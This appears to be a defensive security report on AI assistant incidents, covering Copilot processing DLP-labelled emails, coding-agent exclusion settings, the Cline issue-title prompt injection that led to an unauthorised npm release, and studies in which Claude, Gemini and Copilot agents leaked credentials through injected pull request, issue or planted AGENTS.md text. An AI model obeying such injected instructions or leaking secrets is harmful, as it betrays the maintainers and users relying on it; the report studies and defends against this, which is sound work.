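Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* (2026) dates the start of the repair to 10 February instead of 3 February. Microsoft later listed the issue as ongoing since 21 January, but The Stack points out that this could be the day the fault began or just the day someone noticed it. Even if the fault began on 21 January, some customers probably had no working policy for these two folders for at least 30 days. Microsoft has not disclosed how many customers or emails were affected.

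The advisory was easy to overlook because it began by describing reports of Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", which sounds like a complaint about the quality of the summaries. The press took two weeks to report on it.

Microsoft was best placed to prevent the failure, by testing the policy on each mail folder before releasing the code. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros notes that every confidential message someone sends ends up in Sent Items, so it is an obvious folder to test.

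### Permission for the user and permission for Copilot

Microsoft replied that the fault gave nobody access to "information they weren't already authorized to see". That is plausible, because Microsoft described the emails as ones the user had written. It also makes the incident much less serious than one in which colleagues could read each other's mail. Microsoft's claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept, because the DLP policy was meant to keep these emails out of Copilot's answers and failed to do so.

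Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, objects that the question is whether Copilot had permission to process the emails, since the user's access was never in doubt. Access rights determine which people may open a message, while a DLP policy can also determine which automated systems may use it. A lawyer may reread a letter to a client even if the firm has decided that no AI service should process it. LawFuel's *Microsoft's Copilot AI Read Your Confidential Emails* therefore calls Microsoft's assurance cold comfort for firms that handle privileged material. A summary is also new text, which the user can paste into an unlabeled document.

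Freestone lists legal memos and health information among the emails that Copilot processed. He gives no source for the list, and Microsoft has not said what the emails contained. He also reports that the UK's National Health Service flagged the issue internally, but that does not show that Copilot summarised any patient records.

More broadly, Freestone argues that the labels, the policy and the assistant all belonged to one platform, so a single bug defeated the protections and customers had no independent way to notice. He wants a separate layer of control, which his employer, Kiteworks, sells. The criticism is fair, but the remedy is difficult to apply here because the mailbox and Copilot both run inside Microsoft's service, where an outside product can't easily intervene.

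In *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*, a question on Microsoft's help forum, Banerjee (2026) asked how vulnerable the protections were. Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, answered that nothing can protect data from a provider's deliberate or accidental code changes. Customers of any cloud service have this problem.

### How a label reaches Copilot

A sensitivity label does not keep Copilot away from a file unless an administrator has attached a consequence to it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be marked "Highly Confidential" while no rule for Copilot refers to that label. Microsoft offers three main ways to connect the two:

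- **A DLP rule** names the label and tells Copilot not to process items that carry it. According to Microsoft, Copilot may still cite such an item, so a revealing title can appear in an answer.
- **Encryption** can come with the label and give people the right to view a file but not to copy text from it. Microsoft says that Copilot will not summarise the file for those people.
- **An advanced label setting** stops Word, Excel and PowerPoint from sending a file's content to Copilot and similar services. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) explains that administrators can reach it only through PowerShell, a command-line tool. It also disables some useful features, including a DLP check in the older version of Outlook.

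The advanced setting originally blocked only some services. By October it blocked every feature that analyses content in supported versions of the three programs, according to Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026).

Ordinary encryption would not have protected the emails in Sent Items. Whoever encrypts a message keeps every right to it, including the right to copy text, so Copilot can always return the message to its author. Copilot cannot read items protected by Double Key Encryption, in which the customer holds one of the two keys needed to open the content, and a bug in how Copilot selects emails should not change that. However, Microsoft intends Double Key Encryption for a customer's most sensitive data, so it is not practical for all confidential mail.

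Conventional software is supposed to check a confidential label and withhold the content before Copilot's model writes an answer. Microsoft's explanation suggests that the error was in that software rather than in the model's response to an instruction. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told TechInformed that a confidential label "doesn't always mean the AI will follow that instruction". Her warning is useful to anyone who relies on written instructions to a model, but it doesn't quite describe this failure.

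The software also has to find the label. When someone opened a file in Word, the service behind Copilot used to look up the label through the file's address in Microsoft's cloud storage. A file on the user's own disk had no such address, so the DLP rule did not apply to it. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that Word, Excel and PowerPoint would pass the label directly to the service, which extends the rule to files stored anywhere. In June, Microsoft expected to finish this change by the end of the month.

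Several differences between applications remain in Microsoft's documentation:

| Material | What the label or DLP rule does |
|---|---|
| Labelled emails sent since the start of 2025 | The rule keeps the content out of Copilot's answers |
| Older emails, and calendar invitations | The rule does not cover them |
| A file that the user uploads with a prompt | DLP does not scan the contents |
| Chats and meetings in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service | Copilot does not recognise labels that protect them |
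| Files in a labelled Teams group or SharePoint site | They do not inherit the group's or site's label |
| Labelled files that Channel Agent, an assistant in Teams, can reach | A DLP policy cannot stop it from summarising them |

Channel Agent checks whether the person asking may read a file but not whether everyone else in the channel may, so its answer can disclose the file's contents to colleagues who can't open it.

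Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* (2026) argues that such inconsistencies allowed the bug to surface, but Microsoft's account doesn't support that. The gaps in the table are documented limits, whereas the policy was supposed to cover sent mail, so an administrator who had read all the documentation would still have expected the policy to work.

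### Exclusions for source code

This system mostly does not cover source code. The DLP rule for Copilot that Microsoft 365 for IT Pros describes applies to email, Office documents and PDF files, while source code and .env files are plain text. Software teams instead list the files that an assistant should not read, using three common methods. An ignore file in the project lists paths for the tool to skip. A content exclusion does much the same through settings that an administrator controls. A deny rule forbids a coding agent to take a particular action, such as reading a certain file.

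All three usually work by file name or location, which is cruder than a label. If a developer copies a password from .env into a test script, a rule for .env does not protect the copy.

In its guidance, Defra recommends an ignore file for GitHub Copilot, `.github/copilot-ignore`, but does not specify which Copilot features, if any, apply it. Code completion, chat and an agent that runs commands may each read a file in a different way, so a team should look for the ignore file in GitHub's current documentation and test each feature before relying on the file.

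Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code is more specific. It describes a setting, on by default, that leaves files ignored by git out of the suggestions shown when a user picks a file to mention. A developer who doesn't see the .env file in the list could easily conclude that the agent can't read it, but the setting controls only the suggestions.

A deny rule for reading .env blocks Claude Code's own file tool, but a program that the agent starts can still open the file. Claude Code, like Codex, has an operating-system sandbox for those programs. The sandbox also applies the deny rules' paths, so if it is on, one rule can cover both the file tool and the programs.

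| Claude Code setting | The agent's file tool | Programs started from the terminal | Connected MCP servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git's ignore list | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Deny rule, sandbox off | Blocked | Can still open the file | Probably not blocked |
| Deny rule, sandbox on | Blocked | Blocked | Probably not blocked |

The last column is an inference from Anthropic's description of the sandbox as a limit on shell commands. An MCP server has its own access, so one that can read files might return the contents of .env without using either of the agent's other routes. Companies can restrict which servers their developers connect. If a server needs file access, they should limit it to as few folders as possible.

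In the version of the documentation from June 2026, the sandbox is off by default. It works on macOS, Linux and the Linux environment within Windows, but not on Windows directly. Several other defaults favour convenience:

- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it. An administrator can make the program exit instead.
- Claude Code can run a command outside the sandbox through a special option, unless someone has disabled that option.
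- Commands on an exception list always run outside the sandbox.
- A setting that allows reading a path overrides one that forbids it. A company that wants a firm limit has to specify that only its centrally managed exceptions count.

A company can put all of these in managed settings, which individual users and projects cannot override.

### Settings in the tool and limits in the operating system

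A deny rule without a sandbox resembles the DLP policy for Copilot. In both cases, the product that would read the data also contains the code that is supposed to withhold it, and the exclusion works only if every route to the data includes the check. Microsoft's code evidently failed for two mail folders. A coding agent has many more routes to data, since it can run almost any program on the computer.

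The operating system applies its limit when any program tries to open the file, so new agent features and test scripts the agent writes don't need their own checks. The agent's software must still start the sandbox with the right settings, and a bug there could leave the sandbox open. A team can avoid that dependence by running the agent in a container or on a separate machine that never had the file.

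An operating-system limit can also block legitimate work. If an agent is fixing a failing database test and the sandbox blocks .env, the test can't read its password either. The developer may be tempted to turn off the sandbox to finish the job. A separate password for a test database avoids this, because the task then doesn't need anything in the blocked file.

### Testing an exclusion with a harmless file

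*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) advises organisations to test whether Copilot applies their labels and policies. In an example from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, the writer sent an email labelled confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Microsoft had already repaired the fault in that organisation's account, so the test shows that the policy worked after the fix, but also that Copilot can still reveal that a blocked email exists.

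The test result can depend on which folder holds the message and how long the tester waits after changing the policy. During the failure, a labelled message in the inbox would probably have passed, while the same message in Sent Items would have failed. Microsoft says a changed policy can take up to four hours to affect Copilot, and Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found that some new policies take much longer. If Copilot summarises the message an hour after the change, the policy may just not have taken effect yet.

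Bertram recommends asking the same question before and after the policy applies. The method also suits a coding agent:

1. Write an invented phrase in a file that the exclusion should cover. Keep the phrase out of the file's name and out of every prompt.
2. With the exclusion off, ask the agent what the file contains. If the phrase doesn't appear, the test could not reveal a failure either.
3. Turn the exclusion on and start a new session, because the context of the old one still contains the phrase.
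4. Ask for the contents through every route the agent has: its file tool, a project search, a harmless script that opens the file, and each connected tool that can read files.
5. Search the whole session transcript for the phrase.

The last step is necessary because a model may read the file and then decline to repeat its contents. The test would appear to succeed, although the contents had already gone to the provider. For the same reason, the test file should never contain a real password.

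One attempt per route is usually enough to test a fixed rule, which should give the same result each time. If the outcome depends on a model, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a few attempts without a leak are weak evidence that the route is blocked. If the contents got through in one attempt out of ten, five attempts would show no leak 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), and the team would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

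Teams should repeat the test after each update to the tool, and on every operating system their developers use. A cloud provider can change its code without customers noticing, so testing on a regular schedule is safer for cloud services. Asking Copilot each week about a labelled message in Sent Items could have alerted an organisation to the failure before Microsoft's advisory did. Administrators could then have switched off Copilot for the staff who handle the most sensitive mail.

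## The Cline incident: from a GitHub issue to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers report five million installs. In December 2025 they set up a second agent, built on Claude Code, to sort issues filed in Cline's public GitHub repository. For seven weeks, anyone with a GitHub account could give this second agent instructions by writing them in an issue's title. Eight days after Cline removed the agent, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's software.

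### From the first report to the release

In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes how he found the weakness and tried to report it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) largely matches his account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline puts the issue-sorting agent into service |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness through GitHub's private channel and by email |
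| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times, once writing to the chief executive, and receives only a ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and starts rotating credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and Khan warns Cline |
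| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all its old publishing credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 am Pacific time | Someone uses an npm token that still works to publish version 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, 11:23 to 11:30 am | Cline publishes a clean version and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

Khan's first report thus went unanswered for 39 days. Cline later told him that its response time had been "unacceptable".

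Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that the attacker exploited "the same flaw" on 17 February. By then the agent was gone, but a token that someone had probably stolen earlier still worked.

How they stole it is less certain than some reports suggest. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a blog that presents the use of a malicious issue title as fact, but neither Khan nor Cline has identified such an issue. Khan points to the failed release jobs, which showed traces typical of a tampering tool he had published for research. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says the route is unclear. His explanation is likely, since the agent followed his injected text in every test he ran on a copy of the repository. If the failed jobs were signs of the theft, it happened before Khan went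 public, so delaying his disclosure further would not have protected Cline.

### What version 2.3.0 did

The attacker added one instruction to the package, which made npm also install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with broad access to the computer it runs on. Cline compared the release with the previous version and found the main program identical. The attack did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors.

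Two security vendors disagree about how dangerous the attack was. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, describes OpenClaw as a persistent back door that could expose credentials and run commands. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, rates the impact as low and compares the attack to a prank, because the release did not start OpenClaw's background service. Likhith also cites a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the release fetched the latest version, which came after the fix. Plate's assessment fits this release better, although the attacker could have used the same token to deliver software that steals passwords.

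Likhith counted about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours. The number of developer machines may be lower than the 4,000 in LWN's headline, because automated jobs also download packages and one machine can do so repeatedly. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days to 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours, so the count looks like ordinary traffic. According to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026), Microsoft's security team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. OpenClaw did reach some users, but nobody has published a reliable number.

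StepSecurity, Likhith's company, flagged the release after 14 minutes. Cline's legitimate releases came from an automated GitHub job and carried a signed record of their origin, while this one came from a user account and had none. Users who had waited a few days before updating would have avoided it. GitHub (2026), which owns npm, reports that its update tool now waits three days by default before proposing a new version. It also announced in June that npm version 12 would turn off installation scripts by default, a change that would have stopped this release from installing OpenClaw automatically.

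### Four boundaries between an issue and a release

Each of the four weaknesses let someone with little authority reach something more privileged.

Cline's workflow inserted the issue title into the agent's prompt, so text written by outsiders reached the agent. Limiting the agent to issues from known contributors would prevent this, but projects set up such agents mainly to handle reports from strangers. Attackers know about these agents. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that 17 of 43 injection attacks on GitHub addressed an agent that sorts issues.

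**The agent could run commands.** Cline called this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", the ability to run commands on the machine that handled the issue. The safeguard is to withhold general command tools from agents that read public text. Khan recommends allowing such an agent only to read files and perform the few GitHub operations needed to sort issues.

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested a similar restriction on agents that review pull requests, using real GitHub jobs in temporary repositories. With restricted tools, the agents still completed four of five ordinary reviews, and the number of successful attacks fell from nine to five. Four of the remaining attacks distorted the review and the fifth increased the owner's bill, but none stole a credential. Being unable to run commands should limit an agent that only labels issues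 even less. Such an agent could still post a misleading comment or disclose something it had read, so it should have no access to private files.

**The sorting job shared storage with the release job.** Cline had limited the sorting job's permissions so that it could read the code and edit issues but not change the code. However, the job could still write to the cache, a store of files that GitHub's CI service keeps so that jobs can reuse them and save time. The nightly release job loaded software libraries from the same cache. Someone who controlled the sorting job could therefore plant files that the release job would run with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

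A release job can avoid this by downloading its libraries afresh. Cline has since removed the cache from every job that handles publishing credentials, which makes builds a few minutes longer. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced a more general fix in June. Jobs that outsiders can trigger and that run in the main branch's context can no longer write to that branch's cache. Cline's sorting job appears to be one of these. GitHub also lets teams set each job's access to the cache. These changes cover only the cache, so a team whose jobs share a machine or a folder has to separate them itself.

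**An attacker could reach a long-lived publishing credential.** The nightly job published test versions, but a token from it could publish to all of Cline's users, because the two editor marketplaces tie a token to the publisher and Cline used the same npm package for test and ordinary versions. Khan recommends a separate package and publishing account for test versions.

npm also offers trusted publishing, in which a CI job proves its identity and receives a short-lived credential for the release. Plate found from npm's records that Cline had already set this up but apparently still allowed publishing with ordinary tokens. The attacker could simply use the older method. Cline has since got rid of its long-lived npm tokens.

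### Why the rotation failed

On 9 February Cline deleted the wrong npm token. Staff then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

The anonymous message gave Cline another chance to find the mistake. The sender claimed to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, an editor marketplace, and was right about npm. Cline maintains that it had replaced the OpenVSX token the day before, which would mean that part of the claim was false or out of date. Cline told Khan on 11 February that the rotation was complete, and the attacker used the npm token six days later.

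Trying the old token on npm to see whether it was rejected would have revealed the error. Cline now requires staff to test the revoked credential or match its fingerprint, a short code that identifies it. The team should keep a secure copy of the old credential until it has run the test.

A test can't help with a credential that nobody thought to revoke, as happened in the case described in Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). On 11 May 2026, malicious code from another npm attack ran on the monitoring company's build machines and leaked credentials. Grafana Labs rotated the ones it had identified but missed one. Three days later an attacker began using it to copy the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay.

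A team therefore needs to list every credential the compromised job could reach, including those it may not have used, before rotating any of them. Grafana Labs eventually suspended all its GitHub applications and rotated every credential that might have been accessible. Doing so at the start would have disrupted more work, but the company would not have had to work out which credentials the attacker had.

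### Which control is strongest?

A more resistant model might have ignored the issue title, but the evidence is mixed. Khan's text worked every time against Claude Opus 4.5, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. Isbarov and colleagues tried to steal credentials or manipulate reviews through issue and pull request text on three other Claude models, and every attempt failed. They used different texts and a different setup, so their results don't contradict Khan's. But two of the three models followed similar instructions when these were in a project configuration file.

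Each of those attacks ran only five times, and Isbarov and colleagues calculate that five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. Even a much lower rate would be dangerous in a public repository, where an attacker can keep opening issues. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Attempts that repeat the same text may not be independent, since most of the researchers' repeated runs ended the same way, but an attacker can also change the text.

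The other controls don't depend on the model. The May attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, crossed one of the same boundaries without relying on an AI agent. According to InfoQ (2026), the attacker used a pull request to tamper with the project's shared cache. The release job later loaded the altered files, which published malicious versions through trusted publishing without the attacker stealing an npm token.

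| Control | Would it have stopped Cline's release? | Would it have stopped TanStack's? |
|---|---|---|
| No commands for the issue-sorting agent | Yes, if the attacker came in through that agent | No |
| No shared cache for the release job | Yes, if the attacker stole the token through the cache | Yes |
| Trusted publishing only, with ordinary tokens disabled | Yes | No, the attacker used trusted publishing |
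| Verified rotation after disclosure | Yes | No, the attacker did not need a stolen token |

Isolating the release job is the strongest of the four because only it addresses both attacks. It is also easier to maintain. A project may have many jobs that outsiders can influence, and any of them could later gain a new tool or permission, but it usually has only a few jobs that publish software. If those jobs load nothing that a less trusted job has written, a mistake elsewhere is much less likely to reach users.

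Isolation would not have protected the sorting job, which held a key to Anthropic's service, so removing the agent's access to commands is still worthwhile and would probably be the quickest change. Trusted publishing limits what an attacker can do later with a stolen token, but the TanStack attack shows that it doesn't help while the attacker controls the release job.

Since May, npm has also offered staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. It could have stopped both attacks, because neither a stolen token nor a compromised release job would have been enough to publish. Maintainers have to turn it on, and a project with nightly releases would need an approval every night, which maintainers might start giving without checking. Even so, a maintainer would have had good reason to question a release that nobody on the team had started.

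## Pull request text that made three coding agents reveal keys

Cline's issue-sorting agent handled text from strangers in a job that also held a key. Agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub had the same weakness. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) describes how he made all three disclose credentials by writing text on GitHub. He worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on the Google and GitHub agents. He calls the attack "Comment and Control", a play on "command and control", the servers that attackers use to direct malware. His attack needed no such server because both the instructions and the credentials passed through GitHub.

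### What the three agents had in common

All three agents ran in GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. In each case, a single job held secrets, read text that an outsider could write, and could publish its results on GitHub. These are the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

| Agent and its task | The outsider's text | What the agent disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for vulnerabilities | The title of a pull request | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token, in a comment and in the job's log |
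| Gemini CLI Action, which handles issues | An issue's title and comments | A Gemini API key, in a public comment |
| GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes code to resolve an issue | An issue, part of which a human reader could not see | Four credentials, in a pull request that Copilot opened |

The attacks on the three coding agents used different texts, and only the attack on Claude used a pull request title. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* instead describes one injection that worked on all three.

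Claude Code Security Review inserted the pull request title into its prompt and did not limit which tools the model could use. Every command the model ran inherited the job's environment variables, including the keys. Preventing the model from running commands would have stopped this attack.

The Copilot result is more worrying because GitHub had built three defences against this kind of theft. A filter removed secrets from the environment of the commands Copilot ran, but other programs on the same machine still had them. A secret scanner checked Copilot's work before publication, but it recognised tokens only in their usual form. A firewall limited outgoing connections, but it had to allow connections to GitHub, where Copilot publishes its work. All three gaps would have mattered much less if the credentials had been kept off the machine where the agent runs commands.

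Guan calls this the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across three major agents. The security company Aikido had described the same pattern in December 2025 and listed Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Codex among the agents at risk. However, Guan had reported the Claude flaw privately by then.

### The vendors' responses

Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also expose keys, which it could. In November, Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, which is in the critical range, and paid a $100 bounty. It also blocked the command that had revealed the keys. Guan objects that other commands reveal the same information, so it is safer to list the few tools a reviewer may use than to forbid dangerous ones one by one.

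Google paid $1,337 and credited the researchers. GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report after seeing evidence from Copilot's code that the filter was meant to prevent this exposure. GitHub paid $500 in March 2026 and described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation" that it was looking for ways to reduce.

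According to Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, none of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version, so they would not receive a patch automatically. Anthropic revised its documentation, but users who had installed the action months earlier had little reason to reread it. In an advisory, the companies could have told those users to update and rotate their keys.

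### Unsafe products or careless users?

Guan blames the vendors' design, which put secrets and powerful tools in the same place where the agents must read outsiders' text. Anthropic replied that its action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In its documentation, the company now limits the action to "trusted PRs" and recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve each run for an outside contributor.

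GitHub's defaults for pull requests support Anthropic's position. Outsiders normally propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository. Under the ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, GitHub does not give the repository's secrets to jobs started by a fork's pull request. A stranger could therefore have stolen an Anthropic key this way only if the project had chosen a riskier trigger, such as `pull_request_target`. Guan acknowledges this default and notes that some projects override it. However, Anthropic revised its documentation only after his report, so earlier users may not have seen as clear a warning.

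The defence is much weaker for issues. Issues do not come from forks, so GitHub's fork protection does not apply, and an agent that sorts only trusted people's issues would be of little use to a public project. According to Isbarov and colleagues' inventory for GitInject, Anthropic's published example of an issue-sorting workflow let any GitHub user start the agent and did not restrict its tools. GMO Flatt Security points out that Anthropic also ran an issue-sorting agent on Claude Code's public repository. The warning about trusted input concerned a different Anthropic product, but customers could reasonably conclude from the example that public issues were acceptable input.

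In the Copilot attack, a user had to assign the stranger's issue to the agent. That is the ordinary way to use the product, and the user couldn't judge the issue's hidden text before assigning it.

Research presented in August 2026 makes it harder still to blame users. Elad Meged of the security company Novee tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own repositories, with default settings, and stole secrets from all three, according to Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that the companies shipped similar defaults to customers. The flaws differed in detail:

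- **Claude Code:** Meged found three flaws, each after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. In the first, one component approved a value as harmless text and a later component ran it as a program. Anthropic then took away the agent's access to commands, but the agent could still read secrets with pre-approved tools and pass them out through requests to a public website.
- **Gemini CLI:** Google had removed secrets from the environment of the agent's commands, but a command could recover them from the program that started it. The Copilot filter had a similar gap. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and redesigned how the agent decides what to trust.
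- **Codex:** The workflow ran the agent twice in the same folder. Injected text made the first run leave an instruction file there, and the second run, which had more privileges, loaded the file as trusted. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs.

Novee sells automated security testing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Novee debuts Agentic Fix, pushing pentest findings into Claude, Copilot and Cursor* (2026), so it benefits from alarming results. But the vendors patched all these flaws. Meged advises teams to "read the defaults, not the documentation".

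Users who restrict access also depend on the product to enforce the restriction. GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of Claude Code's GitHub action did not check whether a human account had triggered it, so outsiders could start jobs with their own text. The list of permitted tools in Google's action did not work properly. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how researchers combined that fault with a leaked credentials file to get from a public issue to editing rights over a Google Cloud project.

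The argument continued in the autumn. Heaton (2026) reports in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* that researchers at Adversa AI used a web page to make Copilot's command-line agent send out a file of production passwords. GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability and pointed to the user's choices. The user had chosen a mode in which the agent works without asking for approval. But the attack's success also depended on the model, since one carried it out in half the attempts while two others refused. With automatic model selection, the user does not choose the model or see which one is running.

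Anthropic's defence is therefore valid for its security reviewer on GitHub's ordinary trigger, but it does not justify the defaults that failed in the vendors' own repositories. Only the vendors can fix those defaults for everyone, while a project's maintainers are the ones who can check which outsiders can start an agent and which secrets that job can access.

### GitInject's tests on live workflows

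Isbarov and colleagues recorded the attacks that failed as well as those that worked, whereas researchers looking for flaws mostly publish only their successes. Their program, GitInject, opens a pull request or issue containing injected text in a temporary repository. It lets GitHub run the real job, then checks the repository for the result, such as a published token. When an attack aimed to mislead a code review, a language model judged the outcome and the researchers checked every verdict.

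The researchers tried eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. On GitHub, each combination of attack, workflow and model gave the same result in all five runs. The second column below counts an attack as successful if it worked on at least one model. The last two columns leave out an attack that only ran up the owner's bill.

| Agent | Successful attacks, any model | Newest model tested: text in pull requests and issues | Newest model tested: planted configuration file |
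|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 of 7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Codex | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini CLI | 5 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Cline | 2 of 3 | Not comparable | Not tested |

Codex has the worst result in the second column, but two of its five failures occurred only with GPT-4o mini, a small older model. With GPT-5.4, Codex resisted all four attacks in the last two columns. Apart from the billing attack, Cline failed only once, also with GPT-4o mini, when it disclosed the names of the owner's private repositories in response to an issue.

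The planted configuration file was the most effective attack. If the job downloads a proposed change before starting the agent, the agent gives an outsider's unapproved AGENTS.md file the same authority as the project's own instructions. Six of the nine models resisted every attempt to steal data or mislead a review through pull request or issue text, but seven of the nine followed at least one instruction in a planted file. In one test, the file narrowed the scope of the review, and Claude missed a security flaw that it reported when the file was absent.

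Across ten rewordings of each text, all of the planted files still worked against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all of the pull request texts still failed. A model that has learned to reject instructions in strangers' comments may therefore still follow those in a stranger's configuration file, because the program around the model presents that file as the owner's.

Some of the settings were more permissive than GitHub's defaults. The researchers switched Google's workflow to `pull_request_target`, which Google documents with a security warning, because outsiders' pull requests would otherwise have received no secrets. They left Claude Code and Codex on the ordinary trigger, under which a fork's pull request would not normally receive the provider key the agent needs to run. The results for those two agents therefore apply most clearly to projects that provide a key some other way, or to contributors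 who can already create branches.

Running the attacks in real jobs gave considerably different results from simulating them. Isbarov and colleagues compared 69 live outcomes with the predictions of three simulators. Of the 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, one simulator missed 10 and the other two missed all 14, mainly because they did not reproduce the credentials present on a real build machine. Tests can also overstate the risk. An attack suggested by a language model worked five times from the repository owner's account, but the job never started from an outsider's account. Teams that test their own workflows should therefore use an outside account.

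Planted files also worked on GitLab and on an agent for Hugging Face, though the researchers wrote those workflows themselves. On Hugging Face, the researchers stole a token in all five runs using only ordinary pull request text, so a result on one platform may not apply to another.

### Changes that stopped the attacks

The researchers then repeated nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, along with five ordinary review tasks, under different protections.

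| Change to the workflow | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 | Attacks that still worked, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Do not save GitHub's token with the downloaded code | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files from the proposed change | 4 | 3 |
| Token, tool and Markdown changes together | 4 | 2 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
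| Trusted authors plus the token, tool and Markdown changes | 3 | 0 |

The obvious first fix is to stop GitHub's standard download step from saving the job's token beside the code, where an agent can read it. This takes one line in the workflow and had no drawbacks in the tests. It does not protect the AI provider's key, which the job holds elsewhere.

Removing Markdown files, the format of AGENTS.md, stops the planted instructions but also hides legitimate changes to documentation. It may also stop working, since agents have begun to load commands and tools from other kinds of file. With all three changes in place, an outsider could still mislead the reviewer through the pull request text or run up the owner's bill by submitting many pull requests. Each one of the maximum length cost up to $1.11.

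Preventing the agent from merging did not stop any of the nine attacks. The agent can still publish a token, and a misleading review may lead a maintainer to accept a bad change.

Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped every attack in this set, because all of them came from other people. It also lost one task in five, a figure that understates the loss for an open-source project, where outsiders may write many of the pull requests that need review. Anthropic recommends human approval before each run, which is more flexible. But once a maintainer approves, the agent runs with the same weaknesses, so the maintainer has to read the whole contribution first, including any configuration files.

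### Separating reading from privileged action

A more thorough remedy is to divide the work between two jobs, so that the agent exposed to strangers has little worth stealing and cannot change anything. For an agent that sorts issues, this could work as follows:

1. A new issue starts the reading job on a fresh machine. The job can read the public repository, but it has no access to private ones and no permission to write.
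2. The agent reads the issue and returns one label from a fixed list of eight.
3. Conventional software in a second job checks that the answer is on the list. It takes the issue's number from GitHub's record of the event, so the agent cannot redirect the action to another issue.
4. The second job adds the label, using a token that can edit issues but not code.

An injection can still produce the wrong label, but a maintainer can correct that in seconds. Limiting the output to one of eight labels also limits leaks, because that choice carries only three bits of information, while a free-text comment can hold an entire key.

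The reading job does need one credential, a key for calling the model. Attackers obtained this kind of key from the Claude and Gemini actions. A vault like Corvic's could keep the key out of the agent's reach. Otherwise, the team can use a separate key with a low spending limit, which would also cap the cost of processing very long pull requests.

As with Cline's release job, the two jobs must not share files. The second job also should not use a model to interpret free text from the first, since that text could contain the injected instruction. If the jobs need to exchange something longer than a label, conventional software should check its format and treat it only as data.

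A list of permitted actions is also not enough if the reading agent has access to private data. *GitLost* (Levi) describes how the security company Noma used an issue in a public repository to attack GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's own system for running agents, and extract data from the same organisation's private repositories. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) explains that the agent could read across the organisation and post public comments, and reports no confirmed use of the attack outside Noma's demonstration. Posting a comment is a normal action for such an agent, so a check on the type of action would have allowed it. Limiting the agent's access to the public repository would have prevented it from reading the private data.

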